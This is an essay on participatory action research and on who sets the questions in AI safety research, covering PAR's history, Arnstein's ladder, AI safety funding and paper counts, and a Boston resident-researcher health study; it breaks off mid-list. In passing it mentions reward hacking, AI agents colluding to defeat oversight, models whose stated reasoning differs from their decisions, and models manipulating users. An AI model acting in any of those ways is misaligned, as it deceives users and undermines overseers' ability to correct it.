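# Co-produced research as a model for AI safety: who sets the questions when affected communities take part

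## Co-produced research and what it leads one to expect

Participatory action research (PAR) is research done with the people affected by a problem, who help to define it, study it and act on the findings. In a PAR project, for example, the tenants of a damp housing block might decide to find out how many of their children have asthma, ask a university epidemiologist to help with the sampling, knock on the doors themselves and take the results to the landlord. The study would not be PAR if the epidemiologist had picked the subject, written the questionnaire and hired two tenants to hand it out, even if the tenants had done just as much of the fieldwork.

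The two versions differ in problem definition, the stage at which someone decides what is wrong and what to find out. Specialists and their funders usually make that decision, and AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, has its own specialists and funders. Whether people affected by AI systems could help set the field's questions, as the tenants set theirs, depends a good deal on what happened when other fields tried this. It also depends on what "taking part" means, because the phrase covers very different arrangements.

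### What the names mean

In its strict sense, participatory action research (PAR) covers the whole of a study. Vincent, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping key issues and useful theory*, distinguish it from adding a participatory technique to one stage of an otherwise conventional project. Participatory Methods' *Participatory Action Research*, a guide from the Institute of Development Studies in Britain, lists the requirements: participants agree the focus, shape the research questions, choose the methods, play a central part in the analysis and decide what to do about the results. The professional researcher acts as a facilitator and should arrive with a question loose enough for the group to make its own. Cornish, Breton and colleagues (2023), in *Participatory action research*, outline a project design in which the partners build relationships, settle how they will work and reach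 a common understanding of the issue before anyone gathers data.

Community-based participatory research is the public health counterpart of PAR. Barbara Israel and three colleagues at the University of Michigan reviewed it in 1998, in an article that UC ANR's *Introduction to Community-Based Research* summarises and reprints. They distinguish research *in* a community, which treats a neighbourhood as a place to collect data, from research *with* a community, whose members influence every stage. By "community" they mean people who share a sense of identity, so a scattered ethnic group may qualify when a whole city does not. They put a little less weight on action than PAR does, accepting projects with no direct action component if the partners intend the results to inform efforts at change.

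Co-produced research ought to mean research in which academics and non-academic partners share decisions as well as tasks. dos Santos, Mbuo and colleagues (2026), in *Using Paulo Freire's philosophy to share power*, define it by an ethos of power sharing, and Durham University's *Co Inquiry Toolkit* adds that no type of knowledge should take precedence over another. Vincent and colleagues, however, list co-production among the labels for participation that is only partial. Each description fits some projects. Interviews for the University of Bath's *Participatory research benchmarking report* (2022) found no real consensus on terms, and Jenkins and Matthews (2019), in *When Methods Meet*, note that people often bracket co-production with participatory research though they are not identical. A project's label is therefore weak evidence of who decided what. For example, dos Santos and colleagues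 planned co-production workshops within a larger study of families affected by the Zika epidemic in Brazil, but did not plan to use co-production in the study's clinical research or data linkage.

### Lewin, Freire and Fals Borda

The "action" in PAR comes largely from the psychologist Kurt Lewin, whose Research Center for Group Dynamics opened at MIT in 1944. According to infed, an online resource on informal education, studies of religious and racial prejudice for the American Jewish Congress used his model of research directed at solving social problems. In 1946 Lewin described that model as a circle of planning, action and fact-finding about the result. *Community-academic partnerships in HIV-related research* quotes him as writing, "Research that produces nothing but books will not suffice." His model makes the purpose of research clear but leaves open who chooses the problem.

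Latin Americans pressed that second point. The Brazilian educator Paulo Freire attacked what he called the banking model of education, in which teachers deposit knowledge and students receive it. He wanted adults to learn through dialogue about their own circumstances and so develop a critical awareness of the causes, which he called *conscientização* (usually rendered as conscientisation). The dictatorship that ruled Brazil for 21 years censored such ideas and drove many people into prison or exile, but the ideas still spread from literacy campaigns into academic research. When dos Santos and colleagues took their Zika plans to Brazilian academics, they met the objection that "co-production" might be one more way for a rich country's institution to devalue local expertise, so they rebuilt the plan around Freire's ideas.

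In Colombia, the sociologist Orlando Fals Borda put researchers inside a peasant movement. Participatory Methods' *The participatory research of Orlando Fals Borda* describes how his team on the Caribbean coast deferred to peasants in setting the research agenda in the early 1970s. The team researched the history of earlier land struggles and returned it to the peasants as illustrated stories, for use in a campaign to occupy large estates. Rojas Guerra, in *La construcción de la IAP*, dates the foundations of participatory action research (IAP in Spanish) to 1967–1977 and its present name to the early 1980s.

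The Colombian work did not go especially well. The two organisations behind it had closed by 1975, after conflicts within the left and with the peasant association, and the team had only partly achieved the equal relationships it wanted. Fals Borda admitted in *Investigating Reality in Order to Transform It* that the intellectual results also fell short, though later advocates quote this less than they might. The researchers had hoped to learn a great deal from direct contact with organised peasants and workers, but that contact more often confirmed what they already thought than taught them something new. The most useful knowledge came from closed seminars, talks with colleagues and reading.

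### Arnstein's ladder and the stages of a study

Advocates of all these approaches contrast them with consultation, in which an organisation asks people for their views and then decides alone. The standard account of the difference comes from American city planning. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) ranked eight kinds of participation by how much power residents had over the outcome. She drew on her time as chief adviser on citizen participation to Model Cities, a federal programme for run-down urban neighbourhoods.

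| Rung | What happens | An example from Arnstein |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Officials seat residents on committees to win their support | A neighbourhood council signs for a service centre that only refers people to the same old queues |
| 2. Therapy | Officials treat a grievance as a defect in the person who has it | A father complains that a hospital sent his dying baby home, and gets an invitation to child-care sessions |
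| 3. Informing | Officials explain their plans, with no channel for a reply | Providence residents, baffled by jargon, endorse four playgrounds for the white district and two for the black one |
| 4. Consultation | Officials collect opinions and promise nothing | In New Haven, 300 residents vote by show of hands on a proposal already written |
| 5. Placation | Residents advise and officials decide | Most Model Cities programmes, at best |
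| 6. Partnership | Residents and officials negotiate and share decisions | A Philadelphia residents' council holds five of eleven seats on the policy committee |
| 7. Delegated power | Residents hold a majority or a veto | A New Haven neighbourhood corporation holds eleven of twenty-one seats and most of the planning money |
| 8. Citizen control | Residents run the programme and its funds | Black farmers in Alabama elect the board of their own marketing cooperative |

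Arnstein classes informing, consultation and placation as "tokenism". She objects to consultation because officials may act on what they hear, but nothing obliges them to. In Denver, planners assumed that residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education. The residents pointed out that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, which hardly anyone else nearby would do, and the planners agreed to set up credit institutions instead. Arnstein counts this as consultation. It changed the whole purpose of the scheme, but it depended on the planners' goodwill. Without goodwill, the result is what critics now call participation-washing, in which an organisation presents a project as participatory when the people it invited cannot change its aims.

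Arnstein admitted that the ladder was crude, since neither residents nor officials form a single bloc and a real-world ladder might have 150 rungs. It also measures how much power people have but not when they have it, which matters in research because a study has many stages. Israel and colleagues list partnership building, community assessment, problem definition, research design, data collection and analysis, interpretation, decisions about policy and action, and dissemination, after which the cycle may start again. A community researcher, meaning a member of the affected group who trains for research and usually earns a wage for it, might have real authority over the interviews and none over their topic. An assessment of a project therefore has to state both how much power participants had and at which stages.

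The list also omits the decision to fund a study, which normally comes before the partners define the problem. A call for proposals on diet, for example, has already ruled out a study of rents.

### The charge of tyranny

From the late 1970s, non-governmental organisations and United Nations agencies increasingly used participatory methods in development and health work. By 2001 there was enough disillusionment with these methods for a book of criticism, *Participation: The New Tyranny?*, edited by Bill Cooke and Uma Kothari. They asked about three kinds of tyranny. Facilitators with a participatory mandate may override legitimate local ways of making decisions. Group discussion may favour villagers who were already powerful, and its result may then be presented as everyone's view. Participatory techniques may also displace other methods that would have worked better. In one chapter, the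 anthropologist David Mosse described a farming project in western India where the needs villagers expressed were shaped by what they thought the project could deliver. Arnstein had seen much the same in American surveys, in which poor mothers kept asking for playgrounds because they did not know that free health insurance might be on offer and assumed that a small request stood the best chance.

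The usual reply is that these criticisms apply to weak forms of participation. Gaventa and Cornwall (2006), in *Challenging the Boundaries of the Possible*, largely accept the criticism when an agency consults people once and moves on. They argue that participation without a change in power may only make existing arrangements look more democratic. They recommend more participation, through repeated rounds of action and reflection in which people can revise their first answers. Samuel Hickey and Giles Mohan, who edited a book-length response in 2004, argued that participation does change things when it is part of a wider political project.

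The reply is fair to the Colombian and Brazilian founders, who never had one-off village meetings in mind. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about group discussion, because a group can silence its weaker members however early it starts and however much money it controls. Also, if every failure shows that the participation was weak, as the reply implies, then no failure can count against participation. Advocates can avoid this problem by saying beforehand what strong participation consists of, what it should produce, and what result would show that it had failed.

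### Five expectations

Participatory action research (PAR) is a method with political commitments, and its founders did not write it as a predictive theory. Fals Borda never published a manual, and in 2025 Vincent and colleagues were still gathering "working hypotheses" about how PAR works, for whom and in what circumstances. The five expectations that follow are therefore inferences. Each rests on particular passages, but no author states them as a set, and some of the passages concern city planning, where a budget was at stake rather than a research question. Most of the writers also favour participation, which is a reason to look hard for counterexamples.

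*Expectation 1: Whoever holds the budget and frames the topic before partners arrive keeps control of the question.*

dos Santos and colleagues cite an account of power in research that places it with those who direct the scope, hold the budget and lead the analysis. Israel and colleagues report frequent conflict over who receives the grant and who divides it. In New Haven, when residents asked why they had had no part in drawing up the Model Cities proposal, an official told them that it only sought planning money and that they would be deeply involved once the money came. Arnstein plainly thought this was the wrong way round.

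A project would count against the expectation if its funders or academics had settled the funding and the topic before its partners joined, and the partners then replaced the question with their own. Outside funding alone does not make a project a counterexample. The US Presbyterian Church funded Fals Borda's circle, and his team still deferred to the peasants. The PAR toolkit *Participatory Action* describes a harder case, in which university researchers applied for a grant first and then worked out the questions with the wider group. But the application grew out of earlier joint work, so the partners had some involvement before the grant.

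*Expectation 2: Partners who join later change methods and delivery more than purpose.*

This one is about timing, and it could hold even where the partners control some money. Vincent and colleagues warn that participation at selected stages of a conventional study may have limited value, and at worst recruits people into somebody else's agenda. Young (2025), in *Participatory AI?*, sees the same pattern in technology. When companies invite people to improve an existing product, such as by adapting a language model to another culture, those people have fewer chances to challenge the product's premise. An evaluation of Model Cities that Arnstein quotes found residents acting as a watchdog and finally as a "rubber stamp" for plans staff had drawn up.

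The claim is comparative, so a single exception, such as Philadelphia, does not disprove it. The city wrote an application of more than 400 pages and then called a meeting to get it endorsed. Community leaders threatened a protest, won a couple of weeks to review the application, and rewrote the rules for sharing power and the chapter that described their neighbourhood. The expectation would be wrong if late partners regularly changed the aims of studies as well as the wording of questionnaires.

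*Expectation 3: Affected people who define the problem ask different questions, more often about institutions and living conditions.*

The Denver case is the model here, because professionals blamed shoppers' ignorance while residents blamed a shortage of credit. Israel and colleagues argue more generally that conventional health research has stressed individual risk factors and so obscured the contribution of poverty, housing and racism to poor health.

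Testing this expectation takes some care, because Israel and colleagues also make attention to social conditions a principle of community-based research. An academic who believes in that principle will tend to study housing whoever else takes part. Comparing what affected people and specialists each ask about the same subject gives better evidence. The expectation fails if the two lists of questions match, or if affected people ask more about individual treatment and behaviour than the specialists do. It might fail. Gaventa and Cornwall warn that people with little power sometimes repeat the views of those who have more, and Fals Borda's disappointment with what his team learned in the field suggests the same.

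*Expectation 4: They can do so only with pay, time, training, existing organisation and a say over data and publication.*

Arnstein thought partnership worked best when leaders answered to an organised base of residents, and when the residents' group had money to pay those leaders and to hire and fire its own technicians. The Philadelphia council had all of these. It received more than $20,000 a month and used it to pay leaders $7 a meeting and employ its own planners and organisers. Elsewhere, residents attended three to five meetings a week without knowing that they could claim for babysitting and bus fares. Vincent and colleagues add long-term support, and advise tying a project to existing organisations. Israel and colleagues add a say over data. They want researchers to consult participants before submitting anything for publication, and report that partners can mean different things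 by "ownership of data".

The word "only" makes this the easiest of the five to refute. One unpaid group that defined a problem and carried the study through would show that pay is not essential, and a single counterexample would do the same for each of the other conditions. Some conditions may well matter much more than others. Israel and colleagues themselves doubt that training everyone to analyse data is the best use of scarce time, when partners could be interpreting the results.

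*Expectation 5: New questions change what gets studied only where someone with money or authority must respond.*

About fifteen of the first 75 Model Cities came to share power with residents to any significant degree, and in all but one of those, angry residents forced the negotiation. The residents had leverage because the city wanted a federal grant and they could threaten to oppose it. Participants in development projects often had no such leverage. Vincent and colleagues describe participatory projects that produced ideas and enthusiasm, which local power structures then blocked. They also describe successes, including programmes that made progress on entrenched problems of child labour and ethnic conflict. It would be worth knowing who was accountable to whom in those cases.

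This expectation would be wrong if a field changed what it funded and studied simply because the new questions were good, when nobody was under any pressure to take them up. It would not be refuted if an official had a duty to respond and ignored the new questions anyway, because the expectation is only that such a duty is necessary, not that it is sufficient.

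## Who sets the questions in AI safety research now

The first of the five expectations is that whoever holds the budget keeps control of the question, so it helps to know who holds the budgets in AI safety and what they ask for. The answer depends partly on what "AI safety" means. People use the term in two senses, and often argue without realizing they mean different things.

### The narrow sense and the broad sense

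AI safety in the narrow sense is research on misalignment (a system pursuing goals its makers did not intend), misuse, loss of control and catastrophe from highly capable systems. In the broad sense, it covers any serious harm from AI, including harm from systems in use now. A model that would help someone make a nerve agent is a safety problem in both senses. Hospital software that refers too few Black patients for extra care is a safety problem only in the broad sense, and people who use the narrow sense would usually call it an "AI ethics" problem.

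The two fields have different origins. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety in the narrow sense to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the danger that a superhuman AI would pose to human survival. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned this concern into an engineering agenda. One of its five problems was reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. AI ethics grew out of social science, critical theory and applied ethics, and has its own conferences. When something goes wrong, safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to look for a long-standing injustice that the system has learned and spread.

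Official usage is closer to the broad sense. The *International AI Safety Report* sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, meaning effects on society at large such as lost jobs. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) call the report the field's gold standard in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, though Roytburg and Miller complain that it largely neglected bias. The organisations that fund research and act on it mostly use a narrower sense.

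### Developers, government institutes and funders

Companies that build the most capable models publish safety frameworks, which list the capabilities that would require them to add safeguards or hold a model back. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, note that companies design these frameworks internally, without public deliberation or community consultation. Nearly all the frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control. Most have no threshold for discrimination. Two exceptions are NVIDIA's, under which an ethics committee reviews "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

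Silva and Oduro argue that the frameworks determine which tests researchers build, and therefore which research gets funded and published, but they don't fully demonstrate this link. Developers also influence research more directly by paying for it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the Alignment Project, a fund supported by OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several philanthropies. The institute's page *The Alignment Project* reports awards of over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The institute says that OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the total and that the fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) reports that the winners come from eight countries. The fund has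 closed, and the institute thinks it is unlikely to run a similar one in 2026.

The UK AI Security Institute's smaller schemes also start from its own priorities. Its *Grants* page refers applicants to "Problem Books" that describe the research it would like to see. Its Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offered grants of £50,000 to £200,000 to academic institutions and non-profits. A tenants' association with charitable status might have been eligible, but it would have been paid monthly in arrears, against milestones, which is hard for a group with no reserves. The institute has also chosen 20 projects for a programme on systemic safety, which covers what AI might do to hospitals, energy grids and financial markets, so its interests extend beyond AI safety in the narrow sense.

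Philanthropists now spend far more than this. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, reports the largest sums in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million in August alone. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running table on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives expected 2026 totals of $350 million for Longview Philanthropy, $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation and $100 million for Macroscopic. The bulletin's figures are rough. It lists Coefficient Giving at $400 million for 2025, well above the funder's own figure. Even so, Coefficient Giving, with about 70 staff working on the subject, will probably give more this year than the other three combined.

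Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical research started from the risk that AI systems might be misaligned. In another call, Coefficient Giving looks for open questions "relevant for reducing the likelihood of global catastrophe from transformative AI systems". Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) has the most detailed list of questions, including when a model will exploit flaws in its training objective, which tests predict behaviour after release, and how people can supervise a system that is better at the task than they are. Schmidt Sciences offered up to $1 million for smaller projects and $1 million to $5 million for larger ones, with a deadline of 17 May 2026. Applicants could propose other questions that served the same scientific aims.

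Schmidt Sciences drew on "experts in academia, industry, and nonprofits" for its agenda, and the Alignment Project has an expert advisory board. Specialists normally choose the questions for other specialists in science, and there are serious arguments for this when the danger is a catastrophe that nobody has yet lived through. But a community group would usually come to these programmes after others had chosen the subject.

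A Coefficient Giving call on AI and global health, open until 21 August 2026, came closer to the broad sense. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) says it offers $10–30 million for work on AI's risks and benefits, with particular attention to people in low- and middle-income countries. That is at most about 3% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety this year, and the funder still chose the subject.

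### What researchers publish

Grant calls show what funders want. Silva and Oduro made the fullest count of what researchers then produce, to find out whether AI safety deals with racism against Black people. They started from the philosopher Sylvia Wynter's argument that Western thought treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as the standard human being. They derived three expectations about the research literature from this argument and stated in advance which results would contradict each one.

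They collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 main-track papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, excluding 54 papers with no usable abstract. Seven of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing and account for 97.5% of the papers. The other three cover ethics and society.

A language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, sorted each paper into one of four classes: safety in the narrow sense, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. Its instructions were to keep doubtful cases, because a later check could remove papers but not recover them. It kept 8,374 papers. Another version of the model then read these with a much longer prompt, removed those in which safety or ethics was a side issue, and recorded the topic, methods, evidence and harms for each of the rest. That left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

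Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), when they overtook ethics papers. Three topics make up 72% of the safety papers. Interpretability, which tries to work out what goes on inside a model, accounts for 35%. Red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weak points, accounts for 19%, and alignment training, which adjusts how a model behaves, accounts for 18%. Most of the evidence in these papers also comes from models, according to Silva and Oduro's figures.

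| Share of papers that | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| use data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| draw on systems in actual use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| include an audit | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |

The share of safety abstracts that mention harm to people hardly changed while the field grew more than thirtyfold. No safety abstract names Black communities. Of the 254 papers in either field that focus on race, only three use safety vocabulary to describe racial harm.

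Silva and Oduro checked the language model's classification of the abstracts by running samples through a second model from a different family, Gemma 4. The two models agreed on 98% of decisions to keep or drop a paper (Cohen's kappa 0.89) and on 85% of judgements about whether an abstract mentioned social harm (kappa 0.70). Kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect, was only 0.46 for the decision that safety or ethics was central enough for a paper to stay in the study. One of the two researchers judged all 131 disagreements and agreed with the original model on 96. Nobody checked the papers on which the models agreed, so any errors they shared would have been missed. These checks support the large contrasts in the table reasonably well but give little support to any small difference.

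The definition is a bigger problem than the coding. A paper on social bias in language models was classified as ethics unless it treated bias mainly as a frontier-safety problem. So if safety papers contain little about harm to social groups, that is partly because the definition had already put such papers in ethics. Silva and Oduro admit this and offer three measures they describe as independent of the class label. One of them, how often safety papers mention race, is not really independent, because it depends on which papers count as safety. The vocabulary measure is better, since the model coded it separately from the class.

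Under another rule, an abstract that mentioned only catastrophic risk did not count as mentioning harm to people. A paper on preventing an engineered pandemic could therefore fall outside the 11.3%, even though a pandemic would harm many people. The figure measures attention to harms short of catastrophe and is a poor guide to whether safety researchers care about people.

Silva and Oduro worked from abstracts, so they must have missed some participant studies that appear only in the body of a paper. But that applies to ethics papers too, and those report participant data nine times as often as safety papers. The choice of venues matters more, because Silva and Oduro left out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, and by their own account the field grew up mainly outside universities. They found just 28 safety papers on control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological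 risk combined. This probably has more to do with where people publish that work than with a surprising neglect of catastrophe, which is how Silva and Oduro interpret it.

Pooling the two classes gives a rough picture of AI safety in the broad sense. About 55% of the 6,408 pooled papers mention harm to people or social groups, so this share depends heavily on how AI safety is defined. Participants are scarce under either definition, and only about 7% of the pooled papers use data from them. Even that figure overstates participants' role in setting the questions, because it would count a questionnaire that an epidemiologist wrote and tenants filled in. Participatory or community-centred design is the main topic of 94 papers, or 1.5%.

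Roytburg and Miller used a wider definition of safety and studied who works with whom. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for safety and ethics keywords, used a language model to remove false matches, and kept 6,442. By their count, the two fields were about equal in size. In the co-author network, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field, but they also classed 51% of authors with two or more papers as mixed, which suggests that many researchers work on both subjects. Their claim that a few people connect the fields has weaker support than the division between them. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields, but the figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random.

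Roytburg and Miller define safety more broadly than Silva and Oduro do, but the extra papers they include are mostly about technical matters such as robustness. Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 papers across the two datasets. Of the 1,882 that Roytburg and Miller had called safety, Silva and Oduro's model had put 27% in safety, 63% in reliability or general machine learning, and 10% in ethics. The hospital software would still count as ethics. Neither study, then, shows what safety research would look like if the people that software failed had helped choose the questions.

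### What advocates and African researchers asked for

Some evidence comes from a May 2023 workshop held by the Computing Community Consortium, an American body that plans future computing research. About half of the 53 participants were computing scholars, and the rest were members of, or advocates for, communities that AI systems had badly affected. The organisers avoided inviting industry and government so that people could speak freely, though one participant worked at Google.

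*Community Driven Approaches to Research in Technology & Society* (Venkatasubramanian, Gebru and colleagues, 2024) records many complaints about who sets the questions. One organisation found that researchers had named it as a collaborator in a grant proposal without contacting it. Another participant had seen funders pay to add languages to existing social media platforms when many people in the community wanted alternatives. Participants also objected that calls for research on community concerns tend to fund work to identify harms, which communities often already know about, rather than work to end them. Elsewhere in the paper, participants defend research that maps harms without offering solutions. The paper does not reconcile the two positions, which different people may have held.

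They advised funding agencies to involve community members before awarding grants, by consulting them when drafting funding calls, seating them on review panels and letting them lead proposals. If the first expectation is right, involvement would make the most difference at that stage.

Segun and colleagues, a group of 25 researchers and practitioners, organised their agenda around the three risk categories of the *International AI Safety Report*. Their examples of malicious use include faked audio in Kenya's 2022 election and voice cloning in mobile-money fraud. Malfunctions include the failures of systems trained mainly on European and American data, and systemic risks include the loss of call-centre work and the electronic waste that ends up in Accra. They found evidence of activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of 41 African countries. Their plan calls for protecting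 the human rights of those most exposed to harm, and for an African AI safety institute, public education, an early warning system for AI-generated disinformation and an annual African Union forum.

Some of these requests, reworded as questions, look like this beside the Schmidt Sciences agenda.

| Subject | Schmidt Sciences | Venkatasubramanian and colleagues | Segun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
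| Evaluation | Which tests predict how a model behaves in real settings? | Which homeowners gain and which lose from housing appraisal algorithms? | How accurate and fair are detection systems across 25 or more African languages? |
| Oversight | How can people supervise systems more capable than they are? | How can people monitor the agencies that monitor them? | How can African researchers get enough computing power to test frontier models? |
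| Deception | When does a model's written reasoning match how it decided? | Where does official policy on immigrant surveillance differ from practice? | How can communities catch faked audio and video before it spreads? |
| Loss of control | When do AI agents collude to defeat oversight? | — | Could armed groups hijack military AI? |

Under the same headings, Schmidt Sciences' questions are mostly about the model, while those from the workshop and the African agenda are more about the organisations that use it and the conditions in which people encounter it. This matches the third expectation. The lists do overlap. Schmidt Sciences also wants to know when long conversations lead a model to manipulate its user, and Segun and colleagues want an African institute to evaluate frontier models as others do.

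However, the comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. The workshop was a response to the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, and opened with a question about technology that affects civil rights, opportunities and access to services. Participants answered that question, and might have made different requests if the organisers had begun with systems escaping human control. The villagers in Mosse's farming project similarly asked for what they thought was on offer.

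Advocates and scholars are also not the same as affected residents. The workshop's participants included many professors and staff of the American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch, and they warned against letting a few familiar representatives stand in for a whole group. Twenty-five people from universities, research institutes, and policy and technology organisations wrote the African agenda. They may well be right about call centres and electronic waste, but a call-centre worker in Nairobi or a recycler in Accra might rank pay or smoke above anything on their list.

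## Residents as researchers in nine Massachusetts communities

The Healthy Neighborhoods Study is a participatory action research (PAR) project on how new construction and rising rents affect people's health in and around Boston. It started in 2015 and ran for about ten years, funded mainly by the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, an American health philanthropy. Around 45 residents worked on it as paid researchers, with staff from MIT and the Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group. The residents came from six cities (Brockton, Chelsea, Everett, Fall River, Lynn and New Bedford) and three Boston neighbourhoods (Dorchester, Mattapan and Roxbury). Although the study was not about AI, it began as most AI safety work does, with a funder and a subject already in place. Its staff recorded in unusual detail what residents could then change.

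### A study of a property fund

The Conservation Law Foundation helped found the Healthy Neighborhoods Equity Fund, which invests in housing, shops and offices near public transport in places with poor health. According to *A Participatory Action Research Field Guide* (Seeder, Gibson and colleagues, 2020), a study of how those investments affected health received its first funding in 2014. Its two leaders, Vedette Gavin of the Conservation Law Foundation and Mariana Arcaya of MIT, decided that they needed residents to help answer this question and turned the evaluation into a participatory action research (PAR) project. The funding was in place before any community partner joined.

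Gavin and Arcaya also picked the places. *Community change and resident needs* (Arcaya, Schnake-Mahl and colleagues, 2018) describes how the team looked for poor, unhealthy areas with a walkable centre and growing interest from developers. They chose three communities where the fund expected to invest soon and, for later comparison, six similar ones where it had no such plans. They then listed 60 local organisations, partly from web searches, and ended up with eight partners, one of which covered two cities.

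The leaders told these organisations the budget, the timetable and what they could not change. The organisations still won one large change. They wanted evidence about new buildings and also about gentrification, in which richer newcomers and investors push up rents and push out existing residents, and the leaders widened the study to include it. The field guide also lists the health effects of gentrification among the unknowns that prompted the study, so the organisations may have made the subject a higher priority rather than introduced it.

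Arcaya and colleagues stress that the fund had no financial stake in the results. But the Conservation Law Foundation had co-founded the fund and was helping to run the study, so the evaluation was hardly independent in the usual sense.

### Recruitment, pay and training

Each organisation recruited a team of three to five residents, usually people it already knew as volunteers or from its programmes. They had to be at least 16, able to follow a workshop in English, and able to conduct surveys in English, Spanish or Haitian Creole. Most had no advanced research skills, though Seeder and colleagues thought bartending and teaching English were good preparation. More than 60 residents worked as researchers between 2016 and 2020, and half stayed for all four years.

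In the first year the residents earned $15 an hour for 70 hours, or $1,050. *'Together We Know a Lot'* (Binet, Gavin and colleagues, 2025), a reflective case study that eight residents co-wrote, reports that the rate had risen to $20 an hour for about 175 hours a year, or $3,500. The hourly rate is a proper wage, but the yearly total is far below the income from a regular job. Each partner organisation had to provide a coordinator and received a $10,000 stipend for three years of support, which cannot have covered much of the coordinator's salary.

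New recruits took part in four training sessions. In the first, someone read out a story about a mother who told her city council that fumes from a bus depot were giving her family asthma. The council dismissed her. A month later the Environmental Protection Agency reported the same thing, and the council acted at once. Residents often nodded along. The exercise shows why a community might want its own research, but it also strongly suggests to trainees, before they have collected any data, that residents are usually right. The second session went through the questionnaire line by line, the third covered research ethics, and the fourth was a practice round of surveying.

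### How residents wrote the survey

The first residents designed the survey before this training existed. Staff ran five workshops in each of the nine communities between March and August 2016, which took 15 hours of each resident's time. Binet, Gavin and colleagues (2019), in *Designing and Facilitating Collaborative Research Design and Data Analysis Workshops*, describe them step by step:

1. Residents listed ways in which changes in their area affected health.
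2. They turned these themes into research questions, and staff merged the lists from all the groups.
3. They picked the most important questions and the methods for answering them. Every group wanted a survey first and interviews a year later.
4. Staff brought questions that other researchers had already tested. Residents chose among them, reworded some, and began to write new ones where none existed.
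5. Each group saw the others' edits and settled what to include.

Some of the rewording was subtle. One standard scale asked how neighbours would react to someone "spray-painting graffiti", which one group changed to "spray-painting negative words" because people in their area regarded graffiti as art. Residents also thought monthly income was a poor guide to financial security, so the survey asked how hard people found it to pay their bills. Some had experienced discrimination as part of gentrification, and the survey gained a long list of questions about it.

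The groups wanted each other's questions and agreed on a single survey, although staff had expected a common core with a separate section for each community. Only one community added questions that the others did not want. It had a dispute over addiction treatment centres, and its two questions were about the stigma of drug use.

The workshops also settled three guiding questions: how residents' health and opportunities change as their neighbourhood does; how health depends on what developers build, how they build it and for whom; and what part moving and displacement play. Academics and public agencies had drafted the first version of the study's theory from existing research on topics such as green space, exercise, housing quality and healthy food. Residents and the partner organisations added that people needed some control over development to benefit from it, which is the kind of difference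 the third expectation predicts.

### Data collection and the charge of bias

Each team chose four characteristics that its sample had to cover. One team chose age, race, rent burden and length of time in the neighbourhood. The residents mapped where people with these characteristics lived or spent time, then approached them in parks and libraries, at events and on doorsteps, offering a $10 gift card or transit pass as thanks. They surveyed 305 people between July 2016 and January 2017, and checked halfway through whether they were missing anyone. By mid-2020 the project had 3,300 completed surveys and nearly 100 interviews.

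People who study their own neighbourhood may find what they already believe, since they decide whom to stop in the street. Their neighbours may hide debts from them or exaggerate complaints to please them. Some of these residents also joined the study through organisations that campaign against evictions.

Arcaya and colleagues argue mainly that residents collect better data, because they were better placed than outside research assistants to approach people and put them at ease when asking about money. The team also used already tested questions where it could, and chose what to analyse before running any statistical tests, which makes it harder to search the data for a pleasing result. To make that choice, residents arranged cards with the names of survey variables into hypotheses, staff photographed the arrangements, and the academics picked the seven variables with the most support.

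I expect people would sometimes answer questions about rent arrears more frankly with a neighbour and sometimes with a stranger.

 

Arcaya and colleagues report no comparison that would settle this, such as sending outsiders with the same questionnaire to a random share of respondents. They accept that their sample was not random and that the results may not hold for similar areas elsewhere. Somewhat reassuringly, they report that people who noticed more change in their neighbourhood were not in worse health, which is not what they expected. Outsiders would have had commitments too, given who founded the property fund.

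### Ownership of change

During the 2016 workshops, one group of residents proposed measuring whether people felt ownership of the changes around them. Staff passed the idea to two other groups, which suggested which kinds of change and which aspects of ownership to cover. The first group drafted the questions, and the other two tested them on friends and family.

Survey respondents were asked whether they had noticed changes such as new housing, shops, jobs or transport, and then, "are these changes for you?" The second question confused people, so after 22 surveys the residents replaced it with "do you think these changes will make your life better?" Anyone who had noticed a change and answered yes was counted as having ownership of it. For new housing, 119 of 263 people (45%) met this definition.

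Arcaya and colleagues ran their models on the 232 respondents who had given full background details. In the final model, people with ownership of new housing had three times the odds of reporting better health (odds ratio 3.00, confidence interval 1.19 to 7.61, p = .035). This is a fragile result, for several reasons:

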